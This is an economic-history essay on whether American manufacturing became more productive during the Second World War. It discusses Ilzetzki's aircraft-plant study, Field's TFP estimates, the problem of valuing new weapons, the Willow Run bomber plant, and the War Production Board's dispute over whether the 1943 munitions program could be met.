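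Within a year, each extra percent of demand raised both output per hour and TFP by about a third of a percent. If the same ratio held when orders doubled, a plant would build about 26 percent more planes per hour, almost the same as the 25 percent gain the 20 percent learning curve implies when experience doubles. But Ilzetzki's result is mainly about the size of current orders rather than experience. Plants with large orders soon have a lot of experience, so he could barely separate the two effects, and when he included both, the effect of experience faded quickly.

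Ilzetzki (2024), in the published version of *Learning by Necessity*, raised the estimate to half a percent, with a margin of error from just under 0.3 to just over 0.7. The size is uncertain and depends heavily on the instrument, without which the estimate is close to zero. This is surprising, because officials' preference for good plants should have made the estimate without the instrument too high. Ilzetzki suggests that officials also steered work toward areas with spare labor, where plants may have been less productive. That is plausible, but the result then depends on the claim that strategy alone set the mix of aircraft types. The historical record supports that claim quite well. For instance, a War Production Board report on 1944 attributes changes in the aircraft schedule partly to lower combat losses than expected.

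### Plants with no slack

Ilzetzki also asked which plants improved most when orders rose. He measured each plant's use of capacity as the hours it worked divided by the hours it would have worked running around the clock, every day, with as many workers as on its busiest shift. The median plant used 52 percent of its capacity at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 percent, or 60 hours a week, in peacetime. He then split the plants into those that started the war above the median and those that started below it.

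After the same increase in demand, productivity grew 60 to 100 percent more in plants that were already running hard than in plants with more spare capacity. In the published version, an extra percent of demand raised TFP by 0.50 percent in the first group and 0.27 percent in the second. The pattern was similar when strain was measured by long working weeks, high local wages or an official finding of labor shortage. Plants that ran hard also tended to be older, but allowing for age did not remove the difference.

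For example, suppose the fan workshop makes 200 fans a week in 400 hours, at a wage of $1 an hour, and a new order raises the total to 300. Making 300 fans takes 600 hours with the old layout, but only 400 with individual motors on the machines. If the owner can hire extra workers at the normal wage, weekly wages are $600 with the old layout and $400 with the new one, so rearranging saves $200. If everyone nearby already has a job, the extra 200 hours are overtime at $1.50, wages with the old layout rise to $700, and rearranging saves $300. If the change costs the equivalent of $250 a week, the owner will make it only when there are no more workers to hire.

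This is the opposite of what we would expect if war orders had mainly released existing capacity, since the plants with the most slack should then have responded best. Ilzetzki (2021), in slides on an early version of the paper, reported that plants with slack mostly responded by using more of their capacity, while learning took place primarily in plants without slack. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns output and the second concerns output per unit of labor and capital. Productivity also kept rising in 1943 as plants cut back their shifts, so the gains did not come only from using the buildings more intensively.

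The theory does not fit the aircraft industry neatly. Most contracts reimbursed a firm's costs and paid it a fixed fee for each plane, so manufacturers had little to gain from saving on overtime. Ilzetzki takes this to mean that firms would learn even more under ordinary contracts. It could also mean that manufacturers were responding to delivery schedules and a shortage of workers, and hardly at all to costs. In that case, a firm under pressure to cut costs but free to turn away orders might not respond the same way.

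The strained plants also did better only in their response to a given increase in orders. Over 1943 and 1944 as a whole, output per hour grew at least as fast in the plants that had started with more spare capacity. Nearly all the plants were running harder than they would have in peacetime, so the study compares busy plants with very busy ones and cannot show how a plant with half its machines idle, like many in 1933, would have responded. Chodorow-Reich (2021), in a *Discussion* of an early draft, noted that very tight labor markets are rare, which makes the idea hard to test elsewhere.

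### How the plants did it

The most important change was the move from building each plane almost by hand to building planes on a production line. Before 1940, aircraft firms made small batches to each customer's specifications. A Ford executive who visited the Consolidated plant in San Diego compared the work to a tailor cutting and fitting a suit. On a production line, workers assemble interchangeable parts in a fixed sequence, and planners keep every section supplied at the same pace.

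No systematic records showed when plants adopted mass production methods, so Ilzetzki's team searched newspapers, business magazines and company reports for the first mention of each new technique. One report from October 1941 describes a conveyor line at the Martin plant in Baltimore that had halved the hours spent on some sections of a bomber. By the end of the war, nearly half the plants had adopted such methods, with an average of three new techniques each. Plants that had built more planes were more likely to adopt them a year later, but only if they were already using their capacity heavily at the start of the war. Ilzetzki calls this evidence suggestive, which is fair, because newspapers may have written more about the busiest plants.

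Line production partly supports both sides of the argument. Carmakers had used it for decades, so in one sense it was latent capacity that had not yet reached the aircraft industry. Aircraft firms had avoided it because it was expensive at peacetime volumes and because their managers thought a plane had too many parts. War orders removed the first objection, and managers from the car industry helped overcome the second. The gain from copying carmakers might have taken many years to arrive without the war, but only the work of adapting the method to airframes created new knowledge.

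Plants also subcontracted more of their work. Standard parts let small feeder plants, often in towns with spare workers, assemble wingtips and other sections. For the median plant, the share of hours worked in feeder plants rose from 10 to 30 percent. When demand rose, plants that were running hard sent out much more of their work for about a year, while other plants sent out hardly any more than before. Ilzetzki estimates that each 1 percent rise in demand increased the share sent out by 10 percentage points. That cannot hold for larger increases, since a 10 percent rise would then push out all the work, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Many executives told postwar researchers that subcontracting was more trouble than it was worth. Subcontracting clearly helped plants find workers, but it is less clear that it raised output per hour.

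Finally, managers tried to reduce absence. The median plant lost about 5 percent of its hours to absence at the start of 1943 and 9 percent that December. Companies offered buses, childcare, housing and prizes for good attendance. North American's bomber plant in Kansas City gave workers an extra day off and cut absence from 8.2 percent to 3.2 percent by 1945. When demand rose, absence increased less in plants where people already worked long weeks, perhaps because their managers had already had to deal with it. But output per hour counts only the hours people work, so better attendance raised productivity only if absences had disrupted the workers who were present.

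### Whether the lesson lasted

Ilzetzki's monthly data end with the war, so he could not measure the plants' productivity in peacetime. His closest evidence is patent counts. Among plants that had run hard, those that built 10 percent more planes during the war had 1.3 percent more growth in patents from 1945 to 1955, relative to the same comparison among the other plants. This supports Gordon only weakly, since patents measure invention and are a poor guide to how efficiently a firm makes cars or stoves.

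The factories lasted, and the economist J. W. Mason argues in *Guns and Ice Cream* that firms quickly turned much of the wartime investment to civilian use. Skills seem to be less durable. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found that a commercial aircraft maker's production experience faded over time and carried over only in part to the next model. Ilzetzki cites his estimate as a loss of 5 percent a month, which would leave little more than half the experience after a year without production. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field estimates that manufacturing TFP fell by 1.4 percent a year over that period, which is hard to reconcile with Gordon's claim that the lessons spread to the whole sector.

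Knowledge may last longer in a plant's organization than in its workers. At Boeing's Seattle plant, output of B-17 bombers per hour of labor rose by 240 percent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, even though many skilled craftsmen left or became supervisors and new hires often stayed only a year or two. Kazuhiro Mishina, who studied the plant, attributed much of the improvement to how the plant was organized. Managers divided assembly into many small sections so that more people could work on a plane at once, closed the central store of finished parts, and kept only eight to ten days' supplies in small bins on the floor. Keeping small stocks close to the work would be useful in almost any factory, but the detailed division of the B-17 into sections lost its value in 1945, when the military stopped ordering the plane.

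## Whether the war economy became more productive or only larger

Boeing's Seattle plant more than tripled the number of B-17s it built per hour of work, but one plant's record doesn't show whether American industry as a whole became more productive. Wartime output could have risen because people worked more hours, because they had more buildings and machines, or because they got more out of the same hours and machines. The usual account, which *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* follows, is that all three contributed. Field argues that in manufacturing, extra hours and machines explain the whole rise, and that productivity fell.

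### How much slack was left in 1941

The more idle capacity the country still had in 1941, the more it could produce without any gain in efficiency. About 3.4 million people were unemployed at the time of Pearl Harbor, down from 7.7 million, according to a Cato Institute history of the period. Darby's 6 percent unemployment rate for 1941 leaves out people on relief jobs. Gordon and Krenn (2014), in *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41*, regard these people as available to employers because they eagerly left for better-paid private jobs when they could. The official rate of 9.9 percent, which counts them as unemployed, is therefore the better guide to how many people the arms plants could still hire.

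Gordon and Krenn also estimated how far the whole economy was below its potential in each quarter. They drew a line of steady growth through actual output in 1913, 1924, 1928, 1950 and 1954, leaving out 1941 to avoid assuming that the economy was at its potential that year. By this measure, output was 22 percent below potential in early 1939 and 3.1 percent below in the third quarter of 1941. In the fourth quarter it was 0.3 percent above, so the slack ran out a few weeks before Pearl Harbor.

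That result depends on the trend line used for potential output. Gordon and Krenn discuss the possibility that potential output grew slowly in the 1930s, when firms invested little, in which case the economy reached its limit even sooner. They do not discuss Field's view that it grew quickly in that decade. If it grew faster than the trend line before 1941, some slack remained when the war began.

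Gordon and Krenn's evidence from factories does not depend on the line. Steel mills used 20 percent of their capacity in 1932, 82.1 percent in 1940 and 97.3 percent in 1941, about as much as in any year of the war. Machine-tool makers were working around the clock, seven days a week, by January 1941. In Springfield, Vermont, where one company made 5 percent of the country's machine tools, buyers filled both hotels, and the owner told *Fortune* that "the demand is now infinite." Prices across the economy rose 9.3 percent in the year to the fourth quarter of 1941. Steel is the only important industry for which Gordon and Krenn could compare output with capacity, so the rest of their evidence comes largely from the business press. They conclude that there were still plenty of workers to hire, but that a growing share of manufacturers had more orders than they could fill.

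By late 1941, the remaining idle capacity was largely people who had no machines to work at. The government then paid for a great many machines, and how economists count them strongly affects their productivity estimates.

### Field's calculation for 1941 to 1948

Field starts from value added, the value manufacturers add to the materials they buy. He divides it by the prices that consumers paid for durable and nondurable goods, so that inflation does not count as output. He measures labor by combining the number of full-time workers with the length of the average week.

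Capital is harder to measure because the official figures for private capital leave out the many government-owned plants that private firms ran during the war. Field adds them using Gordon's own 1969 estimates. Including them raises manufacturing capital by about 8 percent in 1941, 50 percent in 1944 and 32 percent in 1948. The table applies the usual weights to the seven years from 1941 to 1948.

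| | Growth, percent a year | Weight | Effect on output, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 1.94 | 0.7 | 1.36 |
| Capital, including government plant | 6.75 | 0.3 | 2.02 |
| Output | 1.98 | | |
| TFP (output growth minus both effects) | | | −1.40 |

Field estimates that manufacturing TFP grew by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. Output per hour grew by 3.2 percent a year over the same period, then hardly changed from 1941 to 1948. By these figures, factories used about 40 percent more plant and equipment per hour of work in 1948 than in 1941, but produced about the same amount in each hour.

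The size of the decline is much less certain than the lack of progress. Field put it at 0.35 percent a year in 2011, at 0.55 percent in 2018, when he still counted only private capital, and at 1.40 percent in his 2022 book. The 2018 paper gives a good reason to doubt the largest figure. The government sold many war plants for a fraction of what they had cost, because firms had no postwar use for the products they were designed to make, and some were not built to last. Such plants added little to output in 1948, but the calculation still values them at what they cost. Field argues in the other direction that the capital stock had become younger and contained more short-lived equipment, so it contributed more to production each year than its value suggests. Even if all government plant is left out, TFP still falls slightly.

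Full order books in 1941 might explain part of the drop. If metalworking firms were running at full capacity in 1941 and at a normal pace in 1948, measured TFP was unusually high in 1941. But this is unlikely to account for seven years without growth in output per hour.

According to Field in 2025, Gordon remains a skeptic. Gordon's 2016 book estimates that TFP in the whole economy grew by about 3.4 percent a year in the 1940s, against 1.8 percent in the 1930s. But he measured from one census year to the next, so his 1940s begin in 1940, when many people were still out of work, and his figure counts much of the recovery as progress. Gordon's own paper with Krenn is good evidence against starting in 1940, because it finds that the output gap did not close until the end of 1941.

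Field calculates that TFP in the whole economy grew by at most 2.63 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. That is well below Gordon's figure but close to the 2.80 percent Field finds by a similar method for 1929 to 1941. The two periods differ widely only when he corrects for unemployment in 1941, which gives 3.29 percent before 1941 and 1.80 percent after, and Bakker and colleagues reject that correction. Field (2008), in *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth*, leaves out farming and government and finds that TFP grew more slowly from 1941 to 1948 than before or after. The economy as a whole therefore became more productive in these years, though probably not at an exceptional rate, and most of the gains came from outside manufacturing.

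### How a sector can get worse while its plants improve

According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, manufacturing TFP fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. That would leave it about a tenth below its 1941 level in 1944 and almost a fifth below in 1945. It dropped sharply in 1942, recovered a little in 1943 and fell again in 1944. The 1945 decline was even larger, partly because demobilization disrupted production.

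Most of the fall in TFP to 1944 comes from counting the government's plants. With only private plants counted, TFP is nearly flat. The government's plants enlarged the stock of manufacturing capital by almost 40 percent between 1941 and 1944, which should have raised output by about 10 percent if capital has a weight of 0.3. Field is right to count them, because workers were using them in 1944. Measured TFP fell even though plants ran more shifts than in peacetime, which raises it.

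Field's explanation is that the product mix changed. Suppose a bomb fuse is worth as much as a fan, and the army tells the fan workshop, which can now make a fan in 1.1 hours, to make fuses instead. The first fuses take three hours each. After a month a fuse takes two hours, and after another month one and a half. Then the army orders a better fuse, and the workshop starts again at three hours. The workshop never gets back to 1.1 hours, even though a visitor in almost any week would see the hours falling and conclude that it was becoming more productive.

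Something similar had happened at Ford in 1927, when the company retooled its entire production line to replace the Model T with the Model A and output fell to 400,000 cars, from about 1.55 million in 1926. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, takes the example from Field's book. Ford had sold a million Model As by February 1929, so it lost output in 1927 but benefited from the change for years. During the war, by contrast, many industries retooled at about the same time, some of them more than once, for products they made only briefly. Ships, aircraft and other transportation equipment apart from cars made up 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7 percent in 1944 and 2.7 percent in 1948.

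### Counting a B-29

The fuse example assumed that a fuse is worth as much as a fan. Nobody can assume that about real weapons, as Field shows with two heavy bombers. The B-29 cost on average about three times as much as the older B-24. Suppose a plant that builds 300 B-24s a month switches to B-29s, with the same workers, machines and wages. At three times the cost per plane, it builds an average of 100 a month. Whether its productivity has changed depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth.

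| One B-29 counts as | Monthly output, in B-24s | Productivity | Price of bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three B-24s | 300 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Two B-24s | 200 | Down by a third | Up by half |

Learning by doing does not settle whether the war economy became more productive. If the plant builds 60 B-29s in the first month of the run and 140 in the last, output per worker more than doubles. But if each B-29 counts as two B-24s, those 140 planes equal 280 B-24s, fewer than the plant used to build in an average month.

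The B-29 could fly farther and carry more bombs than the B-24, and it had a pressurized cabin and a computer that helped the gunners aim. It was worth more than any number of B-24s against a target that only it could reach, but it may have been worth fewer than three on a short raid. When a new car costs more than the old model, statisticians ask the maker how much the new features added to the cost and count the rest of the increase as inflation. For computers, they estimate the value of better features from what buyers pay. Field thinks neither method would have worked for bombers, because the government was the only customer. Wartime national accountants assumed that munitions prices were flat, which in the bomber example means counting each B-29 as three B-24s.

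### Doubts about the wartime figures

Field's figures also rest on an assumption, since he divides the value of munitions by the prices consumers paid for other things, many of them under price controls. Munitions were about 40 percent of manufacturing output in 1944. If the country produced 30 percent more of them than his price indexes imply, total manufacturing output was 12 percent higher than he calculates, and the entire fall in TFP since 1941 disappears. Counting a B-29 as three B-24s instead of two raises the measured output of a B-29 plant by 50 percent.

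He replies that the alternatives may be worse. The government later built an index of defense prices that shows them falling during the war. Using it would raise estimates of wartime output, but it raises the same question about new models. The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production looks independent of prices, but by 1944 officials calculated more than half of it by multiplying hours of work by a guess at how fast productivity was growing. It therefore can't be used to find out whether productivity grew.

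Some economists doubt that any price index can make wartime and peacetime output comparable. Fabricant (1942), in *Productivity of Labor in Peace and War*, pointed out that peacetime prices do not suit war production, wartime prices do not suit peacetime production, and a mixture of the two suits neither. Robert Higgs, in an essay published by the Independent Institute, argues that the wartime economy ran on commands and that economists cannot readily compare it with the economy before or after.

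Employers hired many women, teenagers and older people who had never worked in a factory, so an hour of labor in 1944 may have been a smaller input than an hour in 1941. If so, TFP fell by less than Field calculates. He does not adjust for this, partly because employers valued women's dexterity in electronics and small parts. He also thinks experienced men lost much of their advantage when their plants stopped making the products they knew.

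Field admits that his figures for single war years are more uncertain than the comparison of 1941 with 1948, though they fit other records of the period, which describe shortages, hoarding and stop-and-start production. In 2018 he wrote that the country had made productivity gains while it was making munitions, and only later concluded that manufacturing as a whole had become less productive. Field also says that his argument about the postwar economy doesn't depend on the wartime decline, because even if munitions plants became more efficient as a group, the benefit would have ended when they stopped making munitions. He seems right to be more confident about the postwar argument than about the wartime decline. The price data are too uncertain to establish that productivity had fallen by a fifth by 1945, but they don't support the idea of a wartime productivity miracle either.

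None of this conflicts with the gains Ilzetzki found in aircraft plants. His data begin in January 1942 and mostly cover firms that already made planes, so they leave out much of what the country lost when carmakers and appliance makers stopped making products they knew well. He also counted planes as they left the factory. Ford eventually refused to keep interrupting its lines for design changes, and thousands of aircraft flew straight from the factory to one of 19 modification centers, where crews tore out new equipment and replaced it. The plants' hours do not include those crews' labor. Even taken at face value, his figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the growth in aircraft output came from extra hours and floor space.

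### Productivity in other wars

If Field is right about the reasons, manufacturing productivity should also have suffered in other military buildups. In September 1942, Fabricant concluded that output per hour had fallen during the First World War, and he expected it to fall again. In peacetime, he argued, an industry can grow very fast without straining the economy because most others are growing slowly. Carmakers raised their output by many thousand percent between 1899 and 1914 and still found workers, materials and transport fairly easily. In a war, many industries try to expand at the same time. For the First World War, Field also cites a later Bureau of Labor Statistics article, apparently Gody and Searle's *Productivity changes since 1939* (1946), which found that output per hour in manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914.

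Ramey and Shapiro (1998), in *Costly capital reallocation and the effects of government spending*, studied the three large buildups after 1945. They read old issues of *Business Week* to find when businesses began to expect higher defense spending, and chose the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950, an attack on an American barracks in Vietnam in February 1965 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. They estimated that, on average, manufacturing productivity fell relative to its usual path in the years after these dates.

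Their explanation is that military orders go to a few industries, and that machines lose much of their value when they move from one industry to another. Between 1977 and 1987, nine industries, including aircraft, missiles and ships, received 72 percent of the increase in manufacturers' sales to the government. When aerospace plants later closed, their equipment sold for about half the price of similar new equipment, even after allowing for wear. One company bought a wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles an hour and rented it to bicycle helmet designers and architects, most of whom needed winds of no more than 40 miles an hour.

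This evidence comes from only three military buildups, all much smaller than that of the Second World War, which Ramey and Shapiro left out because patriotism and price controls might have distorted the results. Defense spending rose from 6.5 to 15 percent of GDP during the Korean War, but only from about 9 to 10 percent during Vietnam and from under 6 to 7.7 percent in the 1980s. The estimates also cover only about six years after each buildup began, which is too short for most military research to reach civilian industry.

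Nekarda and Ramey's *Industry Evidence on the Effects of Government Spending* finds that industries receiving more government orders produced more and used more hours of labor, but their productivity fell. In the aircraft plants Ilzetzki studied, productivity rose with orders. Both results could be right if, as he argues, extra orders improve productivity mainly in plants that have run out of spare capacity.

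Geloso and Pender (2023) studied living standards in Canada, which entered the war in 1939. In *The myth of wartime prosperity*, they removed military spending from Canadian output and estimated new prices to allow for wartime controls. According to a summary on the website of the research institute AIER, living standards fell, and Canadians were 10 percent poorer by 1943. But when much of what people make goes to the front, they have less to consume even if they work as efficiently as before. Rockoff points out that American consumption was higher in every year of the war than in 1940. Field says that Geloso (2025), in *Understating the economic consequences of wartime mobilization*, provides further Canadian data that support his argument. An introduction to the same symposium, *Economics of the Second World War*, suggests that the American case was probably not an anomaly, but economists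 still need to test this on other war economies.

### What lasted after 1945

Field answers Gordon's claim that people do not forget by arguing that firms had little use after the war for what they remembered. American plants built more than 5,000 each of 21 military aircraft models during the war and had stopped making 15 of them by the end of 1945. Apart from small private planes, only four military models and the Boeing 737 airliner have passed 5,000 since, and the 737 took half a century to reach 10,000. Knowing how to make a B-24 quickly was no longer useful, and knowing how to build planes in general had some lasting value, but mostly for volumes that the industry never needed again. Field finds almost no sign of lessons that applied to factories of every kind. He thinks the war plants mainly used methods that carmakers and refrigerator makers had worked out between the wars.

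American firms made about 7,000 machine tools a year during the Depression and were making them at a rate of 365,000 a year by August 1942. Most tools in the munitions plants could do only one job, and firms scrapped the majority of them when they went back to civilian goods. By the middle of 1946, federal agencies held $14.4 billion of surplus property, about seven times the cost of the atomic bomb project. Some of the wartime investment lasted. Aluminum capacity grew sevenfold between 1939 and 1943, which helped American aircraft makers dominate the postwar market, and the country also kept its new synthetic rubber industry and two long oil pipelines. These additions to capital made the economy larger, but they are not evidence that its factories had become better at using their resources.

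Manufacturing TFP began to grow again after the war, by 1.49 percent a year from 1949 to 1973. That is about half the rate of the 1930s, although the two figures come from different methods. Between 1941 and 1948 the largest contributions to TFP growth came from wholesale and retail trade, railroads, and electric and gas utilities, all of which had received little new equipment. Firms in these industries may have learned from making do during wartime shortages, but they did not learn by filling munitions orders.

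Research suffered too, by one measure. American breakthrough patents, meaning those that were new at the time and widely imitated afterward, peaked in the 1930s and dipped noticeably during the war. This finding comes from a study of patent texts cited in Field's 2023 article, as Conversable Economist quotes it.

Rockoff accepts most of this but suggests that success in the war made engineers more confident and managers more willing to pay for their work. His father, the chief chemist at a small rubber company, advised the War Production Board on synthetic rubber. His father filed 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 a year during it and 1.8 a year from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff found no sign that the later patents used anything specific his father had learned in the war, and he thinks the number rose mainly because the company had grown. But he remembers how proud his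 father was of the wartime work, and wonders whether that pride made his father and the company more willing to try new things. Field doesn't dismiss the idea, though he agrees that it is hard to evaluate. He adds that the same confidence among political leaders may have helped bring about the Bay of Pigs invasion and the war in Vietnam.

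## What set the speed of American mobilization

American factories switched quickly to making weapons. Output of combat munitions rose more than fourfold in 1942 and nearly doubled again in 1943. But the switch took longer than those figures suggest, because much of the preparation happened before Pearl Harbor, and some of it began in 1938 with foreign customers.

### Foreign orders and government factories

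As they rearmed, Britain and France ordered five times as many aircraft from American firms in 1938 as the US military did, according to *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker 2025), and they also paid for new American factories to make engines. The firms needed about two years to fill these orders, so the allies had received only a fraction of the planes when Germany invaded France in May 1940. The new factories could then work on American orders.

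The Air Corps's earlier orders had been small. When Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, it was still working from a 1939 program for 5,500, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, a chapter of the official air force history. The new goal did not specify which types of plane to build, and firms could not prepare until the military had decided how many bombers, fighters and trainers it wanted.

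Ammunition was a different problem, because no civilian industry made anything like it. In July 1940 the country could produce 12 tons of TNT a day, while a single West Virginia plant later averaged 125. The government paid for ammunition factories and hired private companies to run them. Builders had started on 22 by the end of 1940, and a year later at least one of every essential type was working. Shell-filling plants took nine months to build on average. Quaker Oats and Procter & Gamble ran some of these plants, since the Army cared more about a company's management than its experience with explosives. Critics complained at first that the Army was building new plants before it had fully used the old ones. By Pearl Harbor, 57 percent of the War Department's new plant construction was complete, and the complaints stopped.

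The government relied on tax breaks for private investors in aviation until the United States entered the war. It eventually paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expanding and converting aircraft plants, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, and the work was nearly finished within a year of Pearl Harbor.

Cost-plus contracts, which repaid a firm's costs and added a fee, removed most of the remaining risk. A company that had never built a bomber could not quote a sensible price for one, but a cost-plus contract let it start work before anyone knew the right price. *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* (Rockoff 2016) compares the result to the California gold rush. The government would buy almost any quantity of arms at a good price, so companies and workers hurried to supply them without waiting for instructions. Firms with cost-plus contracts faced less risk than the gold miners,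 who could lose money.

### Converting the car industry

Carmakers were harder to attract to war work because they were already busy. In late 1940 Walter Reuther of the autoworkers' union proposed that the companies pool their spare capacity and build 500 planes a day. The companies preferred to keep making cars at full speed and convert all at once if war came, arguing that a half-converted plant was inefficient. Rockoff calls the argument self-serving but sees some logic in it. A busy factory already has managers and workers and needs only new production lines, while the owner of a closed one must also find people.

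The government began to limit production of cars, refrigerators and other durable goods in the summer of 1941, and later banned much of it. Civilian car production stopped in February 1942. Carmakers had to tear out production lines, obtain new tools and train workers on unfamiliar products, but they eventually made almost 90 percent of the bombs that American aircraft dropped. The ban also left tens of thousands of their suppliers without customers. Many turned to making metal parts for munitions, as did firms in other trades. International Silver, a Connecticut maker of tableware, produced shells and parts for bazookas. In 1941 the Army had sent trains around the country with samples of what it needed, so that small manufacturers could see which pieces they might be able to make.

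Many of these firms became subcontractors for the large companies building planes and tanks. This brought in machines that were too far away or too few to be worth a contract of their own, but one late part could then delay a weapon's completion.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, took three years to reach its peak production rate. The Army Air Corps sent Ford letters of intent for the B-24 bomber in February 1941, according to *Chronology*, a timeline of the plant and the housing around it. Ford broke ground on April 18, 1941, and finished its first bomber 17 months later, on September 10, 1942. The plant reached its peak rate 18 months after that.

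Ford planned to make bombers the way it made cars. Presses would stamp identical parts from sheet metal using shaped blocks called dies, and workers would assemble them on a moving line. Dies and lines are expensive to alter, so the method depends on a fixed design, which the B-24 did not have. The Air Corps released eight design changes between September 1940 and December 1941, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*, and more followed after Ford's plant opened. Some of Ford's methods did work well: aircraft makers thought soft dies were gentler on aluminum, but Ford's hard steel dies proved more precise and lasted longer, according to the Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

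The plant also had trouble keeping workers. Ford and the government had assumed that people would commute, but Detroit was nearly an hour's drive away and the government was rationing gasoline and tires. In one month Ford hired 2,900 workers and lost 3,100. In August 1942 state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant in unsanitary conditions. That same month the War Production Board cut a planned town of 6,000 homes to 2,500. The first dormitories did not open until February 1943, five months after the first bomber.

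By then critics were calling Willow Run "Will it Run," and a Senate committee under Harry Truman was investigating it. In April Ford agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers. In September Army Air Forces officials suggested that the government take over the factory, according to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*. By the end of 1943 the plant had produced 1,315 complete bombers, fewer than one in five of the 6,792 it eventually made.

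Then output rose rapidly. In April 1944 workers built 453 planes in 468 working hours, close to the bomber an hour that Ford's production chief had promised. At the plant's peak, more than a third of its employees were women. Employment fell by a third between June 1943 and June 1944, partly because so much of the work had moved elsewhere. Ford was planning to make 650 bombers a month when the government cut its orders in favor of the larger B-29. The plant closed about 15 months after reaching full speed.

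### The feasibility dispute

By 1942 the armed services were ordering weapons faster than the country could make them, and nobody was responsible for adding up the orders. The War Production Board set up a Planning Committee under the economist Robert Nathan, with Simon Kuznets as head of research. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) records the committee's discussions.

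At the first meeting, in February, Nathan compared the military program with national income, raw materials and the labor supply. He calculated that the country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, with a national income of $105 to $110 billion, and about $60 billion in 1943, with a national income of $125 billion. The schedules for 1942 already came to $47 billion, but Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, decided that the country should make every effort to meet them.

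The targets kept growing. By October the military wanted $92 billion for 1943, and work left over from 1942 raised the total to $97 billion. Kuznets put the limit at $75 billion. He showed that if nobody was willing to cut the $49 billion for aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies, everything else would have to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion to stay within that limit. Figures for metals supported him, with copper supplies 26 percent short of what the program needed and aluminum 14 percent short.

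Orders beyond the limit would have spread metal and machine time over more unfinished weapons without adding finished ones, since a bomber that lacks one part cannot fly. HistoryNet describes aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches. Nathan and his colleague Fred Searls thought unnecessary construction was the greatest waste, because new factories were taking steel and workers from existing ones.

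General Brehon Somervell, the Army's head of supply, urged the board to reject and suppress the findings, according to the Hoover Institution's review *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*. But on October 13 the board resolved that the country could not achieve the 1943 program, and Nelson asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to decide which parts could wait until 1944. Kuznets had suggested something similar, and had expected the military to resist a delay less than a formal cut, though the effect would be much the same. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) links the dispute to a key decision about how large the forces would be.

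The economists were right. Munitions output in 1943 came to $56.4 billion by the board's own index. Kuznets's limit of $75 billion also covered factories and military construction, but the country had finished most of its war plants in 1942. It would have had to spend nearly $19 billion on factories and construction to reach his limit, and about $41 billion to reach the military's total. If anything, Kuznets was too optimistic. His limit was a quarter higher than the committee's February estimate.

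Roosevelt's goal of 50,000 planes a year had also seemed impossible, yet American plants built almost twice that number in 1944. Firms had four years to reach and pass that rate. The 1943 program was harder to meet because it was due within about a year, from plants that in many cases were not finished. The military wanted 125,000 planes for 1943, a figure it later raised to 131,000, although officials estimated that the factories in place or under construction could build about 107,000. Output was still below 107,000 in 1944, but by then the planes were heavier and the military had reduced some orders.

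### Metals, rubber and oil

Some shortages came from lost imports rather than the size of the program. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off about 97 percent of the US supply of natural rubber. American firms had made good tires from a synthetic rubber as early as 1934, but natural rubber was so cheap that tire companies saw no reason to invest in a substitute. The government rationed tires, and then rationed gasoline largely to make people drive less and save their tires. Officials spent months choosing among several kinds of synthetic rubber while Standard Oil argued over its patents. A committee under the financier Bernard Baruch settled on Buna-S, a German invention, in September 1942. By May 1943 a Standard Oil plant was making one of the main ingredients, and in 1944 synthetic rubber made up for the lost imports.

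The difficulty with oil was transporting it. Tankers had carried much of the oil that East Coast refineries used, and German submarines sank many of them. In July 1942 the government awarded contracts for a pipeline from Texas, and oil was flowing by February 1943, though the line did not yet reach the coast. The Planning Committee had opposed the pipeline because it thought the steel would be better used on barges and railroad tank cars, which could help sooner. In November 1942 one of its members pointed out that the eastern extension could do nothing for the coming winter. The line was still useful for the rest of the war.

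These projects moved fast partly because engineers already knew how to do the work. Techniques for pumping oil at high pressure through wide pipes dated from the 1930s. Rockoff notes that the atomic bomb was the exception among the war's large construction projects, since nobody knew how to build one when the project began. The pipeline and rubber plants count as uses of latent capacity, although they first needed a great deal of steel and equipment.

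Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, were scarcer than most raw materials in some programs. So were the presses that shaped aluminum for aircraft. In October 1942 the planners doubted that the industry could build more than 112,000 planes in 1943 without taking tools from other work, including synthetic rubber. A month later Nathan blamed the current delays in munitions on poor scheduling rather than a shortage of materials. He said some plants were far ahead of their targets while others waited for parts.

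### Hoarding and the ration for metals

Hoarding could turn a small shortage into a serious one. Suppose ten plants each use 100 tons of copper a month and the mills can supply 950. The shortage is 5 percent, which the plants might cover by wasting less. But each manager knows that a plant without copper has to stop, so each orders 200 tons to build a reserve. Orders now total 2,000 tons. Four plants get everything they asked for and leave half of it in the yard, a fifth gets 150 tons, and the other five get nothing.

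C. W. Chambers, who studied inventories for the Planning Committee, found that stocks had grown faster than sales since 1939 and that many were excessive or badly matched. He blamed this partly on the priority ratings and on loans from the armed services that let contractors buy more than they needed. Manufacturers were supposed to keep stocks to the minimum, but nobody had defined the minimum for each industry.

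Mills used the ratings to decide whose order to fill first, but there was no limit on how many orders could have the top rating. When nearly every order had it, officials split it into ten grades and later added higher ones, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe, but the new ratings soon became common too. In 1942 the War Production Board tried having manufacturers report their needs and stocks to Washington, where officials would decide how much each could buy, but the board had too few people to handle the paperwork.

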